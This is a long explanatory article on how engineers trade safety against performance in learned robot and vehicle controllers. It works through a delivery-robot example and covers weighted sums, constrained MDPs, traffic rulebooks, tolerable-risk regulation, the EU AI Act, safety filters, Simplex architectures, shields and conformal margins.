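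The neuro-symbolic method's results depend on the robot being given every object's correct position, because the researchers wanted to test control separately from perception. If a camera misjudged the vase's position by 5 centimetres, the area protected by the constraint would be off by the same distance.

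## How do engineers settle a trade-off before deployment?

Before deployment, engineers settle a trade-off by setting a rule for comparing designs, then choosing or training the design that does best under it. The rule may be a weighted sum, a limit or an order of priority. Engineers can also work out the Pareto frontier and let people choose from it. The same set of options can lead to different robots, depending on the approach.

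### One choice made in four ways

Suppose the delivery robot's makers have two policies. The fast one earns 10 euros a trip and crashes on 4 per cent of trips. The slow one earns 6 euros and crashes on 1 per cent.

With a weighted sum, the engineer subtracts a penalty λ for each percentage point of crashes:

score = earnings − λ · crash rate.

The fast policy scores 10 − 4λ and the slow one 6 − λ, so their scores are equal at λ = 4/3. With any smaller weight, the highest score comes from using the fast policy for every trip, and with any larger weight, from using the slow one. At exactly 4/3, both policies and every mixture of them score 4.67, so the score gives no reason to prefer a crash rate of 1 per cent to one of 4.

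An engineer who sets a limit maximises earnings among the policies that crash on at most 2 per cent of trips. If the robot uses the fast policy on a share q of its trips, it crashes on 1 + 3q per cent of all trips. The limit therefore allows q to be at most 1/3, and at that share the robot earns 6 + 4/3 = 7.33 euros a trip. Schoellig and colleagues state the general control problem in the same way, as minimising an objective J subject to constraints g(x, u) ≤ 0.

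If safety has strict priority, the engineer compares crash rates first and uses earnings only to break ties. The slow policy wins under this rule, but a robot that never left its dock would rank higher because it would never crash. The quadratic program for stability and safety combines strict priority with weighting. It enforces the safety constraint strictly but allows violations of the stability constraint, with a weighted penalty.

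| Method | What people have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The price of a percentage point of crashes | Always fast below 4/3, always slow above |
| Limit | The highest acceptable crash rate | Fast on a third of trips: €7.33 at 2% |
| Strict priority | Which property comes first | Always slow: €6 at 1% |
| Pareto frontier | Which point to take, after seeing them all | Any mixture, from €6 at 1% to €10 at 4% |

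Working out the frontier first lets people see what each option gives up before they choose one. This works well for two properties, which fit on one chart. Nobody can view the whole frontier for all seven properties that engineers want from a learned system, so people usually set weights or limits for most of them instead.

A weighted sum can also miss a useful design. Suppose the makers add a medium policy that earns 7 euros and crashes on 2 per cent of trips. It beats the slow policy only if λ is below 1, and the fast one only if λ is above 1.5, so no value of λ makes it the best choice. The mixture of fast and slow earns more at the same crash rate, but if the owner doesn't want a robot that chooses its policy at random before each trip, the medium policy is the best option under a 2 per cent limit.

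### Why an average limit may be the wrong requirement

The mixture meets the 2 per cent limit only on average. The robot runs a 4 per cent risk on one trip in three and a 1 per cent risk on the others. If the owner always uses the fast policy in the same building, the people there face the higher risk every day, while everyone else faces the lower one. A 2 per cent limit on each trip would rule out the fast policy.

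Two policies with the same average harm can also differ in how bad their accidents are. Suppose that in 1,000 trips one policy causes 20 scratches on separate trips, each counted as 1 unit of harm, and another causes a single injury counted as 20. Both average 0.02 units a trip, but the worst trip causes 1 unit of harm under the first policy and 20 under the second. Engineers who care about this difference can limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average harm over the worst trips, for example the worst 1 in 1,000.

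Engineers can also set a separate error limit for each situation. Training normally minimises the average error over all the data, so a model may do badly in rare cases if that lowers the average. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, discuss a remedy in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers first list the scenarios the system will meet, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They then require lower error rates where an error would do more harm, give those errors more weight in training, and test each scenario separately.

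Testing each scenario separately takes much more data than testing average performance. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, so 100 scenarios would take about 30,000 trials. The list of scenarios will also be incomplete anywhere new kinds of object can turn up.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

For a robot that acts many times a second, engineers have to choose among policies too numerous to list. Reinforcement-learning researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r. A constrained Markov decision process adds the violation cost c and budget d from the looser definition of safety. The best policy solves

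maximise E[ Σ r ] subject to E[ Σ c ] ≤ d.

If the system is small and the engineer knows all the probabilities, a computer can solve this exactly. The unknowns are how often the robot takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are linear in those frequencies, so the problem is a linear program. Eitan Altman's 1999 book sets out the theory. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, as the one-third mixture does, but with a single budget it needs to do so in at most one state.

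With a neural-network policy and unknown probabilities, engineers usually turn the budget into a weight and adjust the weight during training. Let J_r be the policy's expected reward and J_c its expected cost. The policy is trained to increase the Lagrangian

J_r − λ·(J_c − d),

and after each round the training program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)).

The step size η is a small positive number. While the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises, giving costs more weight. When it is within budget, λ falls, but never below zero.

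With the robot's two policies, the update never settles on one. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and crashes are measured in percentage points. The fast policy scores higher at first and exceeds the limit by 2 points, so λ rises by 0.2 each round. After seven rounds λ is 1.4, above the threshold of 4/3, and the slow policy scores higher. That policy is 1 point under the limit, so λ drops to 1.3 and the fast policy returns. The rounds then repeat in the order fast, slow, slow. Averaged over this cycle, the robot earns 7.33 euros and crashes on 2 per cent of its trips, which is exactly the limit. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a crash rate of either 4 per cent or 1 per cent.

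Neural networks change more gradually than this, and many can represent intermediate policies, so the swings are often smaller, but they still occur. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel pointed out that the usual update is a feedback controller that reacts only to the running total of past violations, and that such controllers tend to overshoot. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change, which damped the swings. Whichever update engineers use, they have to measure the crash rate of the policy they release, because the average over training does not describe that policy.

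### Learning without crashing

A learner that knows nothing about the dynamics learns which actions cause crashes by crashing. Distinguishing a policy that crashes on 4 per cent of trips from one that crashes on 1 per cent takes roughly 200 trips with each and causes about ten crashes in total. A learner that takes only actions it has already proved safe avoids those crashes, but it may never discover that a faster speed is also safe.

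In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei measured how much reward learners lose when trained to be safe. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes while avoiding hazards, and set a limit of 25 units of safety cost for each run of 1,000 steps. Averaged over 18 tasks, a learner with a Lagrangian weight ended training with about 24 per cent of an unconstrained learner's reward and about 3 per cent of its excess over the limit. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every update within the limit, ended with about 78 per cent of the reward but also about 59 per cent of the excess.

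Most of the Lagrangian learner's low reward may be due to the method, since another algorithm could earn more within the same cost budget. Its safety record also looks worse over all of training, when it accumulated about a quarter of the unconstrained learner's cost, which on a real robot would mean real collisions. The target was also lenient, because a robot counts as safe even if it incurs one unit of cost on 25 of every 1,000 steps.

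Training in simulation avoids real collisions, but the results may not carry over to physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements. Experiments on a physical testbed exposed gaps in some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

Prior knowledge helps more. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and moves outwards only as far as a bound on how fast safety can change allows. Suppose the delivery robot, driving at 1 metre per second, stops with 0.6 metres to spare, and its makers know that each extra metre per second uses up at most 0.8 metres of that gap. It can then safely try any speed up to 1.75 metres per second. If it still has 0.3 metres to spare there, it can go on to about 2.1. The guarantee fails if the 0.8 estimate is too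 low, and the robot learns slowly if it is too high. Schoellig and colleagues also note that learners with a model of the dynamics typically need fewer trials on the real system.

### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

A driverless car has to obey traffic law, avoid harm, keep its passengers comfortable and arrive on time. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, published a method that lets engineers leave some rules unranked. Ranking all of these aims would force engineers to settle questions on which they have no opinion, and choosing a weight for every pair would be unworkable.

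A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, such as a car's path through a junction, and returns a number for how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning no violation. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-priority rule that A violates less.

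Suppose the top rule is to hit nobody, and two rules below it, unranked against each other, are to stay in lane and to pass parked cars with a metre to spare. The car has to get past a badly parked van:

| Plan | Impact with a person | Metres over the lane line | Metres short of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | None | 0.3 | 0 |
| Q | None | 0 | 0.4 |
| R | None | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Plan P is better than R because it is no worse on any rule and better on clearance. The rulebook does not rank P against Q. Any plan that hit a pedestrian would rank below all three, however well it kept its lane.

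If engineers later decide that lane-keeping matters more, they can add that ranking, which makes Q preferable to P. They can also merge rules of the same rank into one, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes of this kind preserve the preferences already in the rulebook. A company could therefore keep one set of basic rules and add local ones for each country.

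Strict priorities cause problems when every action carries some risk. A moving car is slightly more likely to hit somebody than a parked one, so a planner that put minimising the probability of a collision strictly first would never set off. Designers avoid this by counting small risks as zero, as the clearance rule does for any gap above a metre. Somebody then has to choose that threshold, which trades safety against progress just as a weight would.

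### Do numerical weights hide value judgements?

The weight of 4/3 in the robot example puts a price on crashes, although it looks like a technical setting. One percentage point of crashes costs 1.33 euros a trip, so the engineer who chooses that weight values a crash at 133 euros. People in the corridor might object to that figure, but they will never see it in a configuration file. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made a broader version of this objection to cost–benefit analysis in their 2004 book *Priceless*, arguing that prices for lives and health present moral choices as neutral calculation. A sum also ignores who gains and who loses, which matters here because the robot's owner gets the earnings while other people get bruised.

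Defenders of numbers reply that every choice between the two policies implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. The 2 per cent limit implies the same price of 133 euros per crash prevented, because tightening it to 1.9 per cent would cost about 13 cents a trip and prevent one crash in every 1,000 trips. If nobody calculates these prices, they can vary wildly. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 life-saving measures in the United States. Some saved money overall, while others cost up to 99 billion dollars per year of life saved. Moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would have saved more lives.

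The reply shows that refusing to use numbers does not avoid the judgement, but it does not justify any particular number or show that the engineer is the right person to choose it. If the makers publish a weight along with the price it implies, people can at least challenge it. For harms that people refuse to put a price on, a limit per person or per trip is easier to defend than a large weight, because enough extra earnings can offset the harm however large the weight is.

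### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They count a system as safe when that risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level society accepts in a given context. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft in commercial service. Setting the level requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The National Academies also say that other design goals must not compromise the safety of a safety-critical system. Under their definition, this makes sense only as a limit, so engineers may pursue other goals as long as the risk stays below the tolerable level.

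Regulators and engineers have several ways to set that level:

- An absolute limit. European rules of 2022 for fully automated vehicles mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure.
- A comparison with what exists. French railway engineers require a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard.
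- A duty to keep reducing risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death to the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

These criteria can give different results. Suppose the delivery robot exposes each office worker to a 1 in 200,000 chance of death a year. That risk is below the British upper limit, but the robot's owner must still fit a softer bumper if one is cheap. If the trolleys it replaces carried a risk of 1 in 500,000, the robot fails the French test, even with the bumper, until its makers cut the risk by at least 60%.

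A stricter limit is not always safer for society. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three US workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn that demanding too little assurance puts people at risk now, while demanding too much may keep them safe today but stifle technology that would protect them from later shocks. They expect the acceptable level to change as people learn what the systems do. They also expect the effects to be unequal across groups, which a single average limit would not show.

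NIST, the US standards institute, lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and resilience, privacy and fairness, and acknowledges that these usually involve trade-offs. For example, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data is scarce. According to the framework, measurement can reveal a trade-off and its size, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and organisations should make it in a transparent and justifiable way. A company that follows the framework can set a lenient limit on risk, provided that it explains why.

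The people who profit from a system should not be the only ones to judge its risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models addresses this within the company. It requires each provider to assign separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. The code covers the most serious risks from these models and does not apply to the delivery robot, but the same division would suit a robot maker.

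### What evidence shows that a system meets its limit?

Engineers often present the evidence as an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can argue for any property. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance case templates for Britain's defence laboratory that cover autonomous systems with learned parts. A case starts from a claim such as "the robot is adequately safe". That claim is too vague to test, so the engineer replaces it with a claim that the robot meets certain requirements, such as at most 2 crashes per 100 trips, and supports the new claim with test results.

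The replacement needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. The engineer has to argue that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. This is the natural place to defend a trade-off, because a robot can meet a 2 per cent limit and still be unsafe if the limit was wrong. If the engineer doesn't support the side claim, it becomes an assumption.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as records showing a 5 per cent crash rate. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, for example if the testers drove only on dry floors. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on this kind of argument. Assurance cases make reasoning easier to challenge, but they can't replace missing data.

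Data are hardest to get for the strictest limits. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet meets a limit of one death per 10 million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, and if the software had a major update in that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

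The National Academies see a gap between learned components and safety standards. An error rate of 5 per cent on the ImageNet photographs counts as excellent, but critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion. They consider statistical learning alone unable to close this gap. The figures are not directly comparable, because ImageNet error is measured per photograph, while limits in safety standards are usually expressed as dangerous failures per hour. A car that takes ten images a second and misreads 5 per cent of them makes 1,800 errors an hour, nearly all harmless if the next image corrects them. But the extra images don't help if the network misreads the same wet-floor sign in every one.

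Designers can meet a system limit without a nearly perfect network. They choose an accuracy target for each component. The National Academies describe this choice as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the remaining error rate and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. If doubling the training data costs more than adding a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the designer may accept a less accurate camera network. Their report recommends that a separate team choose and collect the test data, so that the people who set the target do not also evaluate the results.

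### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. It sets no numerical thresholds and no rule for trading one property against another, so it does not settle, for example, how much clean accuracy a provider may give up for robust accuracy.

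Other parts of the act govern how the provider handles such a choice. Article 9 requires risk management that considers how the requirements interact and strikes an appropriate balance among the measures that meet them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to record any trade-offs the provider made. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance With The European Artificial Intelligence* summarises the guides to Article 15 from Spain's AI supervisor. The guide on robustness treats cybersecurity as essential to robustness, because an attacker who manipulates a system's answers also makes them inaccurate.

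The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. A system placed on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer could therefore have a legal reason to postpone an improvement.

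These duties largely don't apply to driverless cars. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the act applies only in a limited way to motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, and relies on those sectors' own laws to introduce AI requirements.

For the systems that Article 15 does cover, much of the meaning of "appropriate" will come from harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By the time of that update, they had published one harmonised standard and were still developing the others. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17 only, so a provider that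 follows it gets no presumption for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

The draft closest to Article 15's security requirement is CEN's *prEN 18282*, which went out for comment in May 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the draft's scope, which includes poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and mentions objective criteria for deciding on technical measures. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists drafts on risk management and on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision.

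To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage ends in approval. They will then deal with the comments in the next version. A critic who thinks a draft gives up too much accuracy for security may therefore have to wait for that version, while providers already rely on the published text.

Outsiders also know little about who writes these standards. In May 2025, according to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint AI committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more open. Without the affiliations, the public can't check how many of the people who decide what counts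 as "appropriate" are employed by companies that must comply.

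## How is a trade-off managed while the system runs?

Run-time methods let an efficient learned controller act most of the time and restrict it only near danger, whereas a limit chosen before deployment often applies everywhere. If the delivery robot must keep to 0.5 metres per second along a 100-metre corridor because people may be there, the trip takes 200 seconds. Driving at 1.5 metres per second and slowing to 0.5 only for the 10 metres where people are standing reduces the trip to 80 seconds. However, the robot then needs a component that recognises danger in time and overrides the learned controller.

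### A safety filter, step by step

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors, and changes an action only if it would be unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues give a common version:

minimise |u − u_L|² subject to h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The learned controller proposes a command u_L, and the filter sends a command u to the motors. The barrier function is h, the model of the robot's motion is f, and α limits how much h may decrease in one step.

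On the polished tiles, let h = 1 − x, the gap between the robot and the line in front of the glass door. Let α(h) = h/2, so that each push may use up at most half the gap. The filter's model is correct, so it allows for the robot rolling one and a half times as far as ordered. The robot starts 4 metres short of the drop-off point:

1. The learned controller proposes a push of 4 metres, which would carry the robot over the line.
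2. The gap is 5 metres, so the robot may roll at most 2.5. The nearest permitted push is 1.67 metres.
3. The robot applies that push, stops 1.5 metres short and measures its position again.
4. The controller proposes 1.5 metres and the filter reduces this to 0.83, which takes the robot to 25 centimetres short.
5. The controller proposes 25 centimetres. The filter passes this on unchanged, because the robot would use up less than half the gap.

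The filter has changed two of the controller's actions and no longer intervenes. The robot gets within half a metre in two pushes instead of three, because without the filter it overshoots. More often, a filter slows the robot down, and it can leave the robot stuck behind a pillar.

### Barrier functions, reachability or prediction?

The filter needs to know which states are safe. Schoellig and colleagues compare three ways to find out.

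Reachability analysis starts from the forbidden states and works backwards to find every state from which the system can't avoid them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so the filter intervenes only when necessary. The computation usually uses a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

A barrier function doesn't need the grid, but a valid one is hard to find for most nonlinear systems. It usually covers only part of the largest safe set, so the filter blocks some harmless actions.

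A predictive filter avoids computing a large safe set by searching at each step for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still behind the line. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that begins such a plan. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, only simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, to check whether that policy would still work after the proposed action.

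| Filter | Work before the run | Work at each step | Caution | Condition for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up a stored value | Lowest | The model and the assumed disturbances are right |
| Barrier function | Find a valid h | Solve a small problem with one constraint | Higher, since h usually covers only part of the safe states | The same, and h is valid |
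| Predictive | Find a small safe end set | Plan several steps ahead | Falls as the plan gets longer | The same, and the system can stay in the end set |

Engineers can also train a network to serve as the barrier function. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes a way to do this for dangers that are hard to specify, such as driving too close to the car in front. Yang and Sibai infer which states are unsafe from the states an expert avoided. They note that learned barrier functions are easier to design and better suited to larger systems, but are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

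### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on running machines. A monitor switches between two complete controllers instead of adjusting individual actions. The high-performance controller may be an unverified neural network. The fallback is a simpler, slower controller that engineers have usually verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority to situations in which the safety assumptions hold, rather than to verify that controller.

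The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a parked trolley. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, the learned controller can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the robot speeds up until the next check, covering 10.5 centimetres and reaching 1.1 metres per second, and needs 30 more centimetres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the trolley is 41 centimetres away. If the fallback braked only half as hard, the monitor would have to switch at 71 centimetres, so a better fallback gives the learned controller more freedom.

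Switching back to the learned controller is harder. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever once it takes over. One false alarm, or one alarm provoked by an attacker, would then slow the robot for the rest of the day. If the monitor instead hands control back as soon as the gap exceeds 41 centimetres, the robot may alternate rapidly between driving and braking. Switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each is stable on its own. A common remedy is to require a larger gap for switching back, say 60 centimetres.

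Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture for two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright. Its monitor lets the learned controller act only inside a region from which the fallback is guaranteed, by a Lyapunov argument, to rebalance the rod. The second was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Its surroundings were too complicated for such a proof, so its monitor enforces limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The fallback prevented failures caused by the learned component in both machines, but the rover's protection depends on how well the engineers chose its limits.

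Engineers disagree about whether the fallback needs verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes both views. On one view, engineers must verify the fallback and the monitor thoroughly, because the safety case depends on them. One simple fallback is the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. On the other view, the system can check during the run that the fallback's next planned moves are safe, and keep the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification. In their case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide. Checking during the run allows a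 more capable fallback, but it takes computing time at every step.

Even when each component of a machine is protected separately, interactions between components can still break a requirement on the whole system, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns. If the delivery robot had an arm, the arm's fallback might be to hold still and the wheels' fallback to brake hard. Each is sensible by itself, but the robot could tip over if it braked hard with its arm stretched out. The paper's remedy is to write down what each component assumes about the others and derive the switching rules from those assumptions.

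### Shields for discrete systems

A shield does the same job as a safety filter for systems with a finite number of states and actions. Engineers describe the system as a game in which the robot and its surroundings take turns. A program then finds every state from which the robot can avoid harm whatever the surroundings do, and the actions that keep it in those states. The shield can give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the controller's choice if that choice is unsafe.

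To replace an action, the shield has to choose among the safe ones. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compared two ways to do so when the robot's observations arrive late:

- Robustness is the smallest number of moves in which the robot could get into trouble. A shield that maximises it steers the robot as far from danger as possible.
- Controllability is the longest observation delay at which the robot could still be kept safe. A shield that maximises it steers the robot to places where old information does little harm.

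A shield that maximises robustness and one that maximises controllability can recommend different actions. In one example, a robot on a 7-by-9 grid must avoid two squares, and its observation is one step old. It was last seen directly beside one of those squares and has since moved up. Only "up" and "left" are safe. The robustness shield picks "up", and the controllability shield picks "left".

Cano Córdoba proved that the gap between the measures can be arbitrarily large. In a fully predictable environment, a robot can compute its position from its own past actions, so it is controllable at any sensor delay, even one move from danger. In other environments, danger may be many moves away, but the route there may split into two branches, where the safe action in one is fatal in the other. A robot that can't yet detect which branch it is on has no safe choice, however far from danger it started.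 Designers therefore can't guarantee safety with slow sensors by maximising distance from danger.

In tests, though, the two shields usually chose the same action. A simulated robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Each game lasted 2,000 steps, and the figures are averages over 100 games:

| Shield | Treasures collected, no delay → 3 steps | Interventions, no delay → 3 steps |
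|---|---|---|
| List of safe actions | 50.1 → 30.2 | 117 → 182 |
| Replacement, most robust | 42.5 → 26.8 | 91 → 122 |
| Replacement, most controllable | 41.3 → 27.5 | 85 → 123 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected at least a third fewer treasures under every shield, because it had to keep farther from where it last saw the child. The robot collected the most under the shield that intervened most often, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of lost performance. A shield can intervene rarely because it has already pushed the robot away from anything dangerous to approach, including the treasure.

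A shield that plans for the worst behaviour of everyone nearby can be too cautious to be useful. Probabilistic shields instead permit any action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. Cano Córdoba showed that a shield can follow this rule at every step and still fail to keep the system safe overall. Suppose the delivery robot can either wait in a doorway or reverse out, and reversing out is almost perfectly safe. Each minute of waiting carries a 1 per cent chance that somebody walks into the robot. A shield that accepts actions at least 99 per cent as safe as the safest will permit another minute of waiting every time, but over 100 minutes the chance of a collision reaches 63 per cent.

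### Margins that shrink with data

A filter needs a margin for errors in its model, and a fixed margin has to cover the worst expected error. A robot that measures its own errors as it runs can start with a wide margin and narrow it.

One tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at every state and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. Suppose each patch of floor makes the robot slip by a fixed but unknown amount. The standard deviation of that amount is 20 centimetres before any measurement, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A safety margin of two standard deviations starts at 40 centimetres and shrinks to 18 after one measurement on that patch, 10 after four and 5 after sixteen. Unvisited patches keep a margin of 40 centimetres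 unless they resemble patches the robot has measured. The engineer has to specify in advance how alike neighbouring patches are, and if that assumption is wrong, the margin may be too narrow.

Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions and works with any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a network predicts the slip, and the robot has recorded the sizes of 19 recent prediction errors. If nothing about the floor is changing, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among all 20 errors. The robot uses the 18th smallest recorded error as its margin, because the next error has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger. The margin narrows as the network's predictions improve. If the floor changes, the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Giving recent errors more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

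*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a barrier-function filter. A small network learns the difference between the robot's expected and actual motion while the robot moves. The filter requires the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance within the conformal margin around the network's prediction.

They compared it with a robust filter that estimates a bound on the disturbance from recent data and always assumes the worst within it. They flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from three large fans. The drone had to stay a metre from the centre of each obstacle. The figures are averages over five flights:

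| Filter | Time inside the forbidden zone (%) | Average distance from it (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Neural Barriers, learning in flight | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Neural Barriers, trained on 150 seconds of earlier flight | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Neural Barriers, trained on 300 seconds | 1.38 | 0.12 |
| Adaptive filter with a simple formula for the wind | 53 | 0.06 |

In still air, the robust filter kept the drone 13 centimetres from the zone on average, so the wind added 14 centimetres. The filter in *Neural Barriers* cut that extra distance to 3 centimetres when it learned in flight, but the drone then spent roughly 0.6 seconds of a 150-second flight in the forbidden zone instead of 0.1. At their deepest point, the intrusions averaged less than a centimetre. Across the table, the closer a filter let the drone fly, the more often the drone broke the limit, so learning offered new compromises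 but didn't beat the robust filter on both distance and violations. Pan and colleagues don't report how often each filter changed a command.

The amount of data collected before training also matters. The drone in the second row collected at least 2,400 samples, about 20 seconds of flight, before it began training. When it began after 500 samples, it went about 12 centimetres into the zone and spent 1.43 per cent of the time there.

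The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a 90 per cent margin does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a safe flight. The margin in these flights was meant to contain the true disturbance 90 per cent of the time. The filter acts 100 times a second, so a margin that exactly meets this target still fails about ten times a second on average. Most of these failures do no harm, because the drone is not at the edge or the error points the other way.

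The margin used in the flights relied on an approximate measurement of the disturbance. Pan and colleagues also derived a stricter margin that avoids the approximation, and tested both in simulation with a disturbance that changed over time. On average, the robot stayed 0.36 metres from a single obstacle with the approximate margin, 1.59 metres with the robust filter and 2.62 metres with the stricter margin. The stricter margin was therefore more cautious than the robust filter it was meant to improve on. None of the three filters let the robot enter the forbidden zone.

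### Where run-time protection fails

Sometimes no safe action exists. If a delivery robot is moving at 2 m/s when somebody steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of it, braking at 2 m/s² still leaves it moving at 1.4 m/s when it reaches them. Engineers can avoid some of these cases by including the brakes' limits in the safe set, so that the robot slows down before it passes a doorway. For the rest, they can use a soft constraint, which penalises a violation ε by λ₁·|ε| + λ₂·ε². Schoellig and colleagues note that if the problem is convex and λ₁ is large enough, the filter breaks the constraint only when it can't be met. The robot then brakes as hard as it can, whereas without the soft constraint the filter's optimisation problem would have no solution.

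The model behind the filter may be wrong. Suppose the robot is on tiles, but its filter uses the carpet model and lets it use up the whole gap in one push. The filter then passes the 4-metre push unchanged, and the robot crosses the line. With the half-gap rule, the robot actually uses up three-quarters of the gap and stays behind the line. That rule protects the robot as long as the wheels roll no more than twice as far as the model predicts. Such caution is the simplest way to handle model error. Learning is more efficient, but a filter that learns the wrong thing can do worse than one that doesn't learn. In the wind tests, the adaptive filter relied on a formula that didn't fit the wind, and the system spent over half its time in the forbidden zone.

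A filter can also fail because the estimate of the robot's position is wrong. If the error can reach 20 centimetres, the engineer can move the edge of the safe set inwards by that much. Shields for delayed observations likewise permit only actions that are safe in every state the robot might now be in. Neither method works against an attacker who can falsify the position without limit. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor, the fallback and the sensor software in a separate part of the computer, so an intruder who takes over the neural network's operating system can't reach them. This separation doesn't help if a picture held in front of the camera misleads both the network and the monitor. In that case the monitor needs a different kind of sensor, such as a bumper. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to engineering software, cites a similar lesson from nuclear plants, where the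 main worry is that identical copies of software share a fault, and the established defence is to use different designs.

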